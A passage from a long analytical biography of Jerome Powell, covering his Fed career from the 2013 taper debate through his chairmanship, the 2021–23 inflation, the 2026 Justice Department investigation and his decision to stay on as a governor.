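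Janet Yellen, then the Fed's vice chair, gave the main reply. She thought these risks were small compared with the human cost of leaving people out of work, and that no available policy was free of risk. She argued that the Bank of Japan had prolonged its problems with falling prices by repeatedly withdrawing support at the first sign of recovery. Powell feared that losses on the bonds would embarrass the Fed. Yellen accepted that they could hurt its reputation and independence, but said that missing its goals for jobs and inflation for years could do just as much harm.

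Yellen and Powell also argued differently. Yellen usually cited models and economic research, as Saphir, Dunsmuir and Lange noted in *Fed's Powell had little enthusiasm for QE3, transcripts show*, while Powell often cited conversations with business people. In September he said that private equity investors were eager to buy American companies despite the crisis in Europe, and took this as a sign that the economy was fundamentally sound. "They're seeing something," he said. As a former Carlyle partner, Powell could get this kind of information easily, but private equity buyers were also responding to the cheap credit the Fed was providing.

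### The push to stop buying in 2013

At a January 2013 meeting, Powell proposed ending the Fed's bond purchases by the end of the year "whether or not we see a substantial improvement in the labor market", Saphir and Schneider reported for Reuters. The proposal went further than his votes, because the committee had publicly tied the purchases to that improvement. He also warned that the purchases were distorting markets and that there was "every reason to expect a sharp and painful correction", according to The Bond Buyer's *Powell voiced concern in 2013 Fed bond buys were warping markets*.

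At the meeting that ended on May 1, Powell said he hoped to begin cutting the purchases in June and did not expect "a massive reaction of shock from the market". Three weeks later Bernanke told Congress that the Fed might slow its buying at one of its next few meetings. Investors took this to mean that short-term rates would also rise, and they sold bonds. The yield on ten-year Treasury securities rose from under 2 percent in mid-May to almost 3 percent in early September, in what became known as the "taper tantrum".

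Powell still wanted to start cutting the bond purchases. "We've got to jump," he said in June, according to Central Banking's *Powell urged fast end to QE despite signs of taper tantrum*. He blamed the trouble on poor explanation, arguing that the first cut should have looked like a small adjustment because the Fed would still be buying bonds every month, only fewer of them. He wanted Bernanke to explain this at the press conference and compared him to the basketball star LeBron James, who gets the ball at the end of the game.

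The Fed waited until December 2013 to announce the first cut in its bond purchases, from $85 billion a month to $75 billion, and Powell and Yellen both supported it. The new pace took effect in January 2014, and the purchases ended that October.

Powell never voted against the policy, but he may have changed its timing. In *The Duke-Powell-Stein "Taper Caper"*, a 2016 post reprinted by Hedge Fund Alpha, Narayana Kocherlakota quotes Bernanke's memoir on the pressure from Powell, Stein and Elizabeth Duke, a governor who had been a commercial banker. Bernanke worried about losing the three governors' support, told them he could not do his job without the Board behind him, and promised to accommodate them as best he could. Kocherlakota, who was president of the Minneapolis Fed at the time, concludes that this pressure led Bernanke to signal the slowdown when he did. He adds that Powell and Duke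 kept their views mostly inside the Fed, which left investors less prepared and made the tantrum worse.

Kocherlakota had wanted more stimulus, so he had reason to resent the three governors' influence. But the most important evidence comes from Bernanke, who had little reason to exaggerate the pressure he was under. There is less reason to think Powell's silence affected markets much, since Stein had aired his own concerns publicly and investors still misread the Fed.

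### How the doubts look in hindsight

Powell changed his mind about the Fed's asset purchases. In a February 2015 speech he said that their benefits had been substantial and that the risks had not materialized. In January 2019 he said that he had been right to raise his concerns but that "they didn't really kind of bear fruit", since neither high inflation nor asset bubbles had followed. He had also come to think that the purchases had prevented a worse downturn and that the Fed should be ready to use them again in a serious recession.

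This is a little too harsh on his earlier self. In October 2012 he had said that the Fed was overconfident about slowing the purchases smoothly. By the next spring he was overconfident himself, but events that summer proved his earlier warning right. The Fed did start losing money on its bonds in 2022, though only after the much larger purchases of 2020 and 2021.

Powell's argument about the benefits was weaker. Unemployment fell from about 8 percent to under 6 percent during the program, while inflation stayed below the Fed's 2 percent target. This suggests that ending the purchases in 2013 regardless of the job market would have been a risk with little to gain, though it does not show how much of the improvement came from them.

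The economist Scott Sumner makes a criticism that is stronger because it does not rely on hindsight, in The Money Illusion's *Kocherlakota wins 2013 (and Powell loses)*. In January 2013 Kocherlakota told the committee that he expected inflation below 2 percent and unemployment above 7 percent for the next two years, and that most of his colleagues' forecasts were similar. The Fed therefore expected to miss both its goals in ways that called for more stimulus, but Powell wanted less. He could answer that such forecasts left out the danger of a market crash, but he would have had to show that this danger outweighed two years of high unemployment.

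### Treasury trading and LIBOR

Powell also became the Board's specialist in how financial markets operate, an interest that went back to the Salomon Brothers affair. On October 15, 2014, the yield on ten-year Treasury securities fell by 0.16 percentage points and rebounded within about 12 minutes, with no news to explain it. Such swings are worrying because banks and investors rely on being able to sell Treasury securities quickly at a predictable price.

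Staff from the Treasury, the Fed's Board, the New York Fed and two market regulators studied the day's trading and reported in July 2015 that they had found no single cause. High-speed trading firms, which use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second, did more than half the trading on the main electronic markets. Before the swing, traders had sharply reduced the amounts they offered to buy and sell at the going price, so each large order moved the price further. Powell explained the findings in speeches and supported giving regulators better data. In July 2017 securities dealers began reporting their Treasury trades to a central system. The SEC had wanted detailed trading records in 1992, but the Fed and the Treasury, where Powell then worked, thought they would cost too much.

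His other large project was replacing LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate. Lenders used it to set payments on business loans, mortgages and derivatives. Roughly $200 trillion of contracts were tied to the US dollar version alone. Each day a panel of large banks estimated what it would cost them to borrow from other banks without collateral, and an administrator averaged the estimates after dropping the highest and lowest. Traders at several banks had pushed colleagues to submit false estimates that would make the traders' positions more profitable.

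Policing the estimates could not fix the deeper problem that banks had mostly stopped borrowing this way. Three-month loans of the relevant kind totaled less than $1 billion on a typical day, so even an honest bank often had to guess. Powell helped lead the international group of regulators working on new benchmarks, and in 2014 the Fed convened a committee of private firms to choose one for the dollar. In June 2017 the committee picked a rate, now called the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), based on overnight loans secured by Treasury securities. Lenders make hundreds of billions of dollars of these loans every day, so the rate comes from real transactions and is much harder to manipulate.

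SOFR has a drawback for banks. Their borrowing costs tend to rise in a crisis, and LIBOR rose with them, so banks could collect more from their customers. SOFR is based on loans backed by government securities and may fall instead. Some regional banks objected for this reason, but the dollar version of LIBOR ended in June 2023 and SOFR largely replaced it.

### Supervising banks

In April 2017 Daniel Tarullo, who had dominated the Fed's work on bank regulation, left the Board. Powell took over its committee on supervision and led it until October, when Randal Quarles, another former Carlyle partner, became vice chair for supervision.

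Powell wanted to keep most of the structure built after the 2008 crisis and loosen some of its parts. His speeches and testimony from 2013 to 2017 give a fairly consistent picture:

| Rule | What it requires of banks | Powell's position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital requirements | Enough shareholders' money to absorb losses | Keep |
| Liquidity requirements | Enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a run | Keep |
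| Stress tests | Proof that they could survive a severe recession | Keep, but explain the method better |
| Living wills | A plan for their own orderly bankruptcy | Keep, but ask for them less often |
| Volcker rule | No trading for their own profit | Exempt smaller banks and simplify |
| Leverage ratio | Minimum capital regardless of how risky their assets are | Ease for the largest banks |

Powell thought a strict leverage ratio could encourage banks to take more risk. If a bank needs the same capital for a Treasury security as for a risky loan, it has a reason to choose the loan, which pays more.

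Powell also opposed going much further than the existing rules. In his 2013 speech on banks that are too big to fail, he rejected a return to the Glass-Steagall Act, the 1930s law that separated commercial banks from investment banks. He argued that the run that led to the 2008 crisis had started at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, both investment banks that the law's repeal had not affected. He blamed the losses at commercial banks mainly on bad lending and poor risk management. He was more open to limits on the size of banks, but wanted careful study of the costs. The three largest banks had raised their share of US banking assets from 14 percent in 1991 to 32 percent, and he acknowledged that they probably still borrowed more cheaply because investors expected a rescue.

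### Trump's choice

Yellen's term as chair was due to end in February 2018. Presidents Reagan, Clinton and Obama had each reappointed a chair first chosen by a president of the other party, and Trump considered reappointing Yellen. His other main candidates were Powell, the Stanford economist John Taylor and Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor who succeeded Powell in 2026. Trump also considered Gary Cohn, his chief economic adviser.

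Press reports at the time described Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin as Powell's most important backer. Many conservatives preferred John Taylor, an economist known for a formula that sets interest rates based on inflation and the strength of the economy. The formula often gave higher rates than the Fed had chosen, which was unlikely to appeal to Trump, who liked low rates and took credit for a rising stock market.

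Powell offered Trump monetary policy close to Yellen's, but he was a Republican and friendlier to deregulation. In *Who Is Jerome Powell, Trump's Pick to Replace Janet Yellen*, Shen (2017) reported that Powell had called parts of the post-crisis rules "unnecessarily burdensome" and quoted an analyst who saw regulation as the big difference between Powell and Yellen. Shen also pointed out that Trump tended to appoint people from business. Powell's private doubts about bond purchases were not yet known, because the Fed did not release the 2012 transcripts until January 2018.

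Trump announced Powell's nomination as chair on November 2, 2017. At his hearing on November 28, Powell told a senator that no American bank was still too big to fail, which went further than his cautious claims of 2013. The Senate Banking Committee approved him on December 5 by 22 to 1. Elizabeth Warren, the Massachusetts Democrat who cast the only vote against him, feared he would weaken the rules on large banks. The full Senate confirmed him on January 23, 2018, by 84 to 13, with opponents from both left and right.

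### A chair without an economics doctorate

Powell had a law degree, while Bernanke, Yellen and their predecessor Alan Greenspan all had doctorates in economics. News reports often described him as the first non-economist to lead the Fed in 40 years, and some changed this to say he was the first chair in 40 years without an economics doctorate.

The second version is wrong. Paul Volcker, chair from 1979 to 1987, began a doctorate but never finished it, so the gap was about 30 years. He had a master's degree in political economy from Harvard and had worked as an economist at the New York Fed and Chase Manhattan Bank. If he counts as an economist, the last non-economist chair before Powell was G. William Miller, a lawyer and industrial executive who left in August 1979. The first version is then roughly right, since that gap was a little over 38 years. Glaun's date of 1981 for the last chair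 without a graduate degree in economics is about two years too late.

Eugene Meyer, who led the Federal Reserve Board from 1930 to 1933, had founded his own Wall Street investment firm, so the claim that Powell was the first investment banker in the post is also false. Meyer's title was "governor" because Congress did not create the present title of chairman until 1935. Powell was the first former investment banker to hold the job under its modern name, although by 2012 he had spent more years in private equity than in investment banking.

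Critics worried that a chair without training in economics would struggle to challenge the Fed's economists or to respond when standard models failed. Miller was the obvious cautionary example, since inflation had risen sharply during his 17 months as chair. Powell's supporters replied that the Fed already employed hundreds of economists and that a chair also needs to understand markets, deal with Congress and bring a committee to agreement. Timiraos expected Powell's background to make him more cautious about sudden moves and more attentive to market reactions.

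The arguments of 2012 and 2013 support both sides less than they might expect. Powell distrusted the models and underestimated the benefits of the bond purchases, but Stein, one of the country's leading financial economists, joined him in pressing Bernanke to slow the purchases. Lacker, who opposed them outright, also had a doctorate in economics. Powell's market experience did not help him foresee the taper tantrum, a reaction that a former investment banker might have been expected to predict.

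## Chair from 2018 to 2026, and governor since

Powell became chair on February 5, 2018, when unemployment was 4.1 percent and the Fed was already raising rates. It raised them four times that year, to a range of 2.25 to 2.5 percent, and let its bond holdings shrink. Trump complained throughout. Stock prices fell sharply in December, and in January 2019 Powell said the committee would be patient. It then cut rates three times between July and October, and Powell cited slower growth abroad, low inflation and uncertainty over Trump's trade war with China. The cuts left rates at 1.5 to 1.75 percent, while Trump wanted them at zero or below, so it is hard to see the cuts as giving in to him.

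When the pandemic hit in March 2020, the Fed cut rates to near zero in two emergency steps and bought about $1.6 trillion of Treasury securities in three months. It also offered loans to companies, cities and states, with Treasury money to absorb the first losses. It said it could buy up to $750 billion of corporate debt but bought only about $14 billion, because investors began lending again once they knew the Fed would step in. By early 2022 the Fed's holdings were close to $9 trillion, more than twice the $4 trillion that Powell had worried about in 2012.

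### "Transitory" inflation

In August 2020 the Fed adopted a new strategy of aiming for inflation slightly above 2 percent for a while after years of inflation below 2 percent. The FOMC then promised to keep rates near zero until the economy reached full employment and inflation was on course to exceed 2 percent for some time. It also promised to keep buying $120 billion of bonds a month until it saw "substantial further progress". It planned to stop buying bonds before it raised rates, which made it hard to change course quickly.

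By June 2021 consumer prices were 5.4 percent higher than a year earlier. Powell called the increase transitory, meaning that inflation would fade, though prices would stay higher. He gave his reasons most fully in a speech that August. Much of the rise came from a few goods, such as used cars, that were scarce because of the pandemic. Wages were not rising fast enough to drive up prices, and households and investors still expected low inflation in the long run. He also argued that because rate increases take a year or more to have their full effect, raising rates against a temporary shock would put people out of work after the shock had passed.

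The shortages lasted longer than he expected, and inflation spread to rents and services. On December 15, 2021, Powell told reporters how he had come to support ending the Fed's bond purchases sooner. A report just before the November FOMC meeting showed labor costs rising fast, and he briefly considered speeding up then, but he kept to the slower plan that the Fed had already prepared investors for. Strong jobs figures and a very high inflation reading followed within ten days, and he and his colleagues began work on a faster timetable. He had watched investors panic over a change in bond purchases in 2013, which may help explain why he was reluctant to surprise them.

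At a Senate hearing on November 30, 2021, Powell said it was time to retire the word "transitory" to describe inflation. The Fed began raising rates on March 16, 2022, and made ten more increases by July 2023, four of them by 0.75 percentage points, for a total of 5.25 points. Mortgage rates rose from about 3 percent to over 7 percent.

| Month | Consumer price inflation over 12 months | Unemployment | Fed's target range at month's end |
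| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2021 | 1.4% | 6.4% | 0–0.25% |
| June 2021 | 5.4% | 5.9% | 0–0.25% |
| November 2021 | 6.8% | 4.2% | 0–0.25% |
| March 2022 | 8.5% | 3.6% | 0.25–0.5% |
| June 2022 | 9.1% | 3.6% | 1.5–1.75% |
| July 2023 | 3.2% | 3.5% | 5.25–5.5% |

### Whether the Fed acted too late

The table shows the case against Powell, which is that the Fed responded to inflation too late. When the Fed first raised rates, inflation was around 8 percent and unemployment was below 4 percent. It had stopped buying bonds only the week before.

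In a radio interview in May 2022, Powell said that with perfect hindsight it would probably have been better to raise rates a little sooner, though he was unsure how much difference it would have made. He has also pointed out that most forecasters made the same mistake.

Powell still rejects the charge that the 2020 strategy caused the inflation by putting too much weight on jobs. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Powell’s Press Conference* (April 29, 2026), he called the inflation a global shock caused by closing and reopening economies, stimulus "and all that". He said that on a graph of ten big economies, nobody could pick out the United States.

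That comparison is weaker than it looks, because most of the other central banks also kept rates very low through 2021 and may have made the same error. But Powell is probably right that an earlier start would not have prevented the peak. If the Fed had begun raising rates in September 2021, most of the effect would have come after the June 2022 peak. An earlier start would more likely have brought inflation down sooner after the peak, perhaps with a lower final rate.

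The recovery went better than most critics expected. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary who had warned of inflation in early 2021, said in June 2022 that controlling it might take five years of 6 percent unemployment. Unemployment stayed below 4 percent until May 2024, while inflation fell by about two-thirds. This suggests that much of the inflation came from shocks that faded, as Powell had argued, though they took two years to fade instead of a few months. The higher rates probably also helped by keeping people from expecting high inflation to last.

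Prices did not come back down, however, and in mid-2024 they were about 20 percent higher than at the start of 2021. Inflation also never settled at the Fed's target while Powell was chair. It was 3.5 percent on the Fed's preferred measure in March 2026, which Powell attributed largely to tariffs and to oil prices after the conflict in the Middle East.

### Reappointment and the bank failures of 2023

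President Biden nominated Powell for a second term on November 22, 2021, eight days before Powell stopped calling inflation "transitory". Some people suspect from the timing that Powell waited until his job was safe. The run of bad data in early November is enough to explain the change, though it does not rule out that he waited.

The main opposition came from Democrats who were more concerned about bank regulation and climate change than about inflation. Elizabeth Warren told Powell in September 2021 that he was a "dangerous man to head up the Fed", saying he had repeatedly weakened bank regulation. Other progressives said he had done too little about the financial risks of climate change. His term as chair ended in February 2022 before the Senate voted, so he stayed on as temporary chair. The Senate confirmed him on May 12 by 80 to 19.

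Warren's warning seemed more justified a year later, when Silicon Valley Bank failed. The bank, the country's 16th-largest, had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as the Fed raised rates. In March 2023 its customers, most of whom had far more in their accounts than federal insurance covered, withdrew over $40 billion in a day. As in January 1991, officials spent a weekend deciding what to do about uninsured deposits, and again they protected all of them. They did the same for Signature Bank in New York. Powell had told a senator in 2017 that no American bank was still too big to fail, but officials had now protected every depositor at two banks that were not among the largest.

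The Fed's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure blamed the bank's managers first, but it also faulted slow supervisors and the lighter rules that the Fed had adopted for banks of that size while Powell was chair. Congress had called for some of that loosening in a 2018 law. Randal Quarles led the rule changes, and Powell supported them.

### Remarks on artificial intelligence

At his press conference on September 17, 2025, Powell said that artificial intelligence was probably one reason recent graduates were struggling to find work, since some employers could use it in place of new hires. He called this partly a guess, said it was hard to know how large the effect was, and thought the general slowdown in hiring mattered too.

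On October 29 he said that investment in data centers had become a major source of growth. He doubted that this investment depended much on interest rates, because companies were basing it on how they expected AI to affect productivity over the long run. He thought the boom differed from the dot-com bubble of the 1990s because the most highly valued companies had real earnings, but he did not claim to know whether the investments would pay off.

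On December 10 he said he was surprised that productivity had grown by about 2 percent a year for several years. He thought the improvement had begun too early for AI to explain it, though he could see how AI might add to it. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Powell’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), he attributed much of the slowdown in job growth to lower immigration and labor force participation, along with weaker demand for workers, and did not mention AI.

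### Trump's pressure for lower rates

The Fed began cutting rates in September 2024 and had lowered them by a percentage point when Trump returned to office in January 2025. It then held them steady for most of the year. Powell expected Trump's new tariffs to raise prices and wanted to see whether the effect would last. Trump wanted large cuts immediately. He said they would make housing more affordable and save the government about $360 billion a year for each percentage point.

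That figure is roughly 1 percent of the whole federal debt, so it would be right only if the government's interest rate on every Treasury security fell immediately. The government pays the new rate only when it replaces old debt, and much of what it sells has long maturities, for which the Fed does not set rates. If investors thought the Fed was cutting rates to please the president, they might expect more inflation and demand higher returns.

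A president can remove a Fed governor only "for cause", which lawyers generally take to mean misconduct or serious neglect of duty. A disagreement over interest rates would not qualify. In July 2025 the White House found a possible ground in the renovation of two Fed headquarters buildings, which was far over budget. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, began looking into it. Trump toured the site on July 24 and, in front of television cameras, put the cost at $3.1 billion. Powell replied that this figure included a third building that the Fed had finished years earlier.

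The criminal case concerned Powell's testimony about the project to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2025. He had denied that the plans included a private dining room for governors, special elevators or new water features, and said the builders were reusing the old marble where they could. Critics pointed to earlier planning documents that described some luxury features. Powell answered that he had described the project as it stood when he testified, after the Fed had dropped some of the original ideas.

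### The investigation, January to April 2026

On January 11, 2026, Powell announced that the Justice Department had served the Fed with grand jury subpoenas two days earlier and had threatened him with criminal charges. He had mostly avoided answering Trump directly until then, but he now called the testimony and the renovation "pretexts". He said he was threatened because the Fed set interest rates by its own judgment "rather than following the preferences of the President".

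Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney in Washington, defended the subpoenas as ordinary work. She said costs had risen by about $1 billion and the Fed had ignored her office's requests to discuss them. The administration had told prosecutors to give priority to investigating the waste of taxpayers' money. The Fed pays for its buildings from its own income, but it normally passes its profits to the Treasury, so taxpayers eventually bear the cost of an overrun. An overrun is not itself a crime, however, and to convict Powell over his testimony, prosecutors would have had to prove that he knowingly misled the senators about something important.

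In March, federal judge James Boasberg blocked the subpoenas. Courts rarely do this, because prosecutors can use grand jury subpoenas to find out whether someone has committed a crime without first proving one. But a court can block a subpoena issued for an improper purpose. Boasberg wrote that the government had offered "no evidence whatsoever" of any crime by Powell "other than displeasing the president". Pirro said she would appeal.

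The investigation was also holding up Trump's choice to replace Powell, Kevin Warsh, which gave the administration another reason to stop. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican on the Banking Committee, had refused to support any Fed nominee until the matter was over. On April 24 Pirro closed the investigation but said she would not hesitate to restart it. That weekend the Justice Department assured the Fed that it would restart it only if the Fed's inspector general, its internal investigator, referred evidence of a crime. The committee approved Warsh on April 29.

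Powell chaired his last FOMC meeting the same day. The committee voted 8 to 4 to hold rates at 3.5 to 3.75 percent (Federal Reserve, 2026). Stephen Miran, a governor Trump had appointed, wanted a cut. The other three dissenters, all regional bank presidents, supported holding rates but objected to wording that suggested the next move would be a cut. The committee was therefore leaning away from the cuts Trump wanted.

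### Staying on as a governor

Powell's term as chair ended on May 15, and he filled in until Warsh took the oath on May 22. Chairs usually leave the Board when they give up the job, but Powell stayed on as a governor. He told reporters in April that he had long planned to retire, but the events of the previous three months had left him no choice but to stay. He said he would keep a low profile and remain until the investigation was "well and truly over, with transparency and finality".

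Powell said verbal criticism from politicians had never been a problem, but he feared that legal action against the Fed would make it harder to set rates without thinking about politics. He said he was not waiting for the Supreme Court's ruling on Trump's attempt to fire another governor, Lisa Cook, over alleged mortgage fraud.

A reporter asked Powell whether staying on the Board was itself political, because it denied Trump a majority there. Powell said he did not see it that way at all and had no intention of interfering. His motives may be as he described them, but his staying does deny Trump a majority. Trump appointed three of the seven governors, and Powell's departure would let him choose a fourth. A majority can write bank rules and has a say in who runs the regional Reserve Banks, so control of the Board matters even when the FOMC agrees on rates.

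Williams (2026), in *Who really controls the Fed board?*, warned in June that Powell's presence could lead to a power struggle, because few explicit rules govern how the Board runs itself. The votes on rates have shown little sign of one. Kuttner (2026), in *Kevin Warsh Decides Not to Be Trump’s Toady*, reported that at Warsh's first meeting, in June, the committee voted 12 to 0 against the cut that Trump was demanding. By late October rates stood at 3.75 to 4 percent, higher than when Powell stepped down. According to Gioino (2026), in *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*, Cook and Beth Hammack dissented in October because they wanted another increase. Powell voted with Warsh at both meetings.

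### The inspector general's findings

In July 2025, Powell asked the inspector general, Michael Horowitz, to examine the renovation. Horowitz published 120 pages of findings on September 30, 2026. *Fed watchdog finds no crimes in $2.4B building renovation, only mismanagement* (Rugaber, 2026) reported that he had found no reasonable grounds to suspect a federal crime, and *The final verdict is in for the Fed's troubled renovation* (Revell, 2026) reported that he had found no administrative misconduct either.

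He severely criticized the management. The estimated construction cost of the two buildings rose from $921 million in February 2020 to $2.018 billion in December 2024, and the completion date slipped from mid-2024 to December 2027. The Board had started without a full cost estimate and never agreed on a maximum price with the contractor, which would have made the contractor absorb any costs above it. Instead, the Fed in effect paid the contractor's costs as they arose, plus a fee, and prices jumped soon after work began in 2022. A maximum price would not have saved the Fed the whole difference, because a contractor would have charged something for taking on that risk. In 2023 the Fed switched from mostly open offices to mostly closed ones, which delayed the design and efforts to set a maximum price.

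The Fed had blamed the renovation's cost on inflation, asbestos and the demands of outside reviewers, including Trump appointees on a planning commission who wanted more marble. Horowitz accepted that these had added to the cost but said the Fed's own decisions had too. The fountains, elevators and marble that Trump's allies had attacked were not major causes. CBS News' *Fed watchdog finds no laws broken in $2.5 billion Fed renovations* reported that he found no fault with the features the White House had called "ostentatious".

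The findings weaken the criminal case, but they make it harder to dismiss the renovation as only a pretext. Powell led the Board for nearly all of this period, so he bears much of the responsibility, though other governors and the staff shared in the decisions.

### Calls for Powell to leave

Trump responded that evening that Powell should "be forced to resign" and told the attorney general to investigate, according to Heltman's *Trump says IG report means Powell must be 'forced to resign'* (2026). Two days later the Justice Department declined to reopen the case. But Reuters' *DOJ will not reopen criminal probe into Fed’s Powell, spokesperson says* (2026) also reported that Warsh was hiring an independent auditor to check the project's costs, and that Attorney General Todd Blanche had not ruled out a new investigation if the audit found evidence of a crime. Powell can reasonably argue that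 this is not yet the "finality" he asked for. His opponents can answer that an auditor may always find something, so his condition lets him stay as long as he likes.

On October 4 Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, said it was time for Powell to leave the Fed. Fox Business' *Trump economic advisor says 'it's time' for Powell to leave Fed* (2026) reported Hassett's argument that a former chair's continued presence was "completely unprecedented" and damaged the Fed's independence. But Marriner Eccles had also stayed on the Board after losing the chairmanship in 1948. He remained until 1951, when he helped the Fed resist the Truman administration's pressure to hold down the government's borrowing costs. Powell knew the story well and had spoken at the premiere of a documentary about Eccles in 2019.

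Powell was still a governor in early November 2026. The Democrats won the Senate that month and can reject any successor they consider too close to Trump. Irwin (2026), in *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now*, suggests that Powell and two other governors may now feel more comfortable leaving early. Nominees to the Board must first go through the Banking Committee, whose next chair is set to be Elizabeth Warren. She opposed Powell's nomination as chair both times but has since defended him against the Justice Department.
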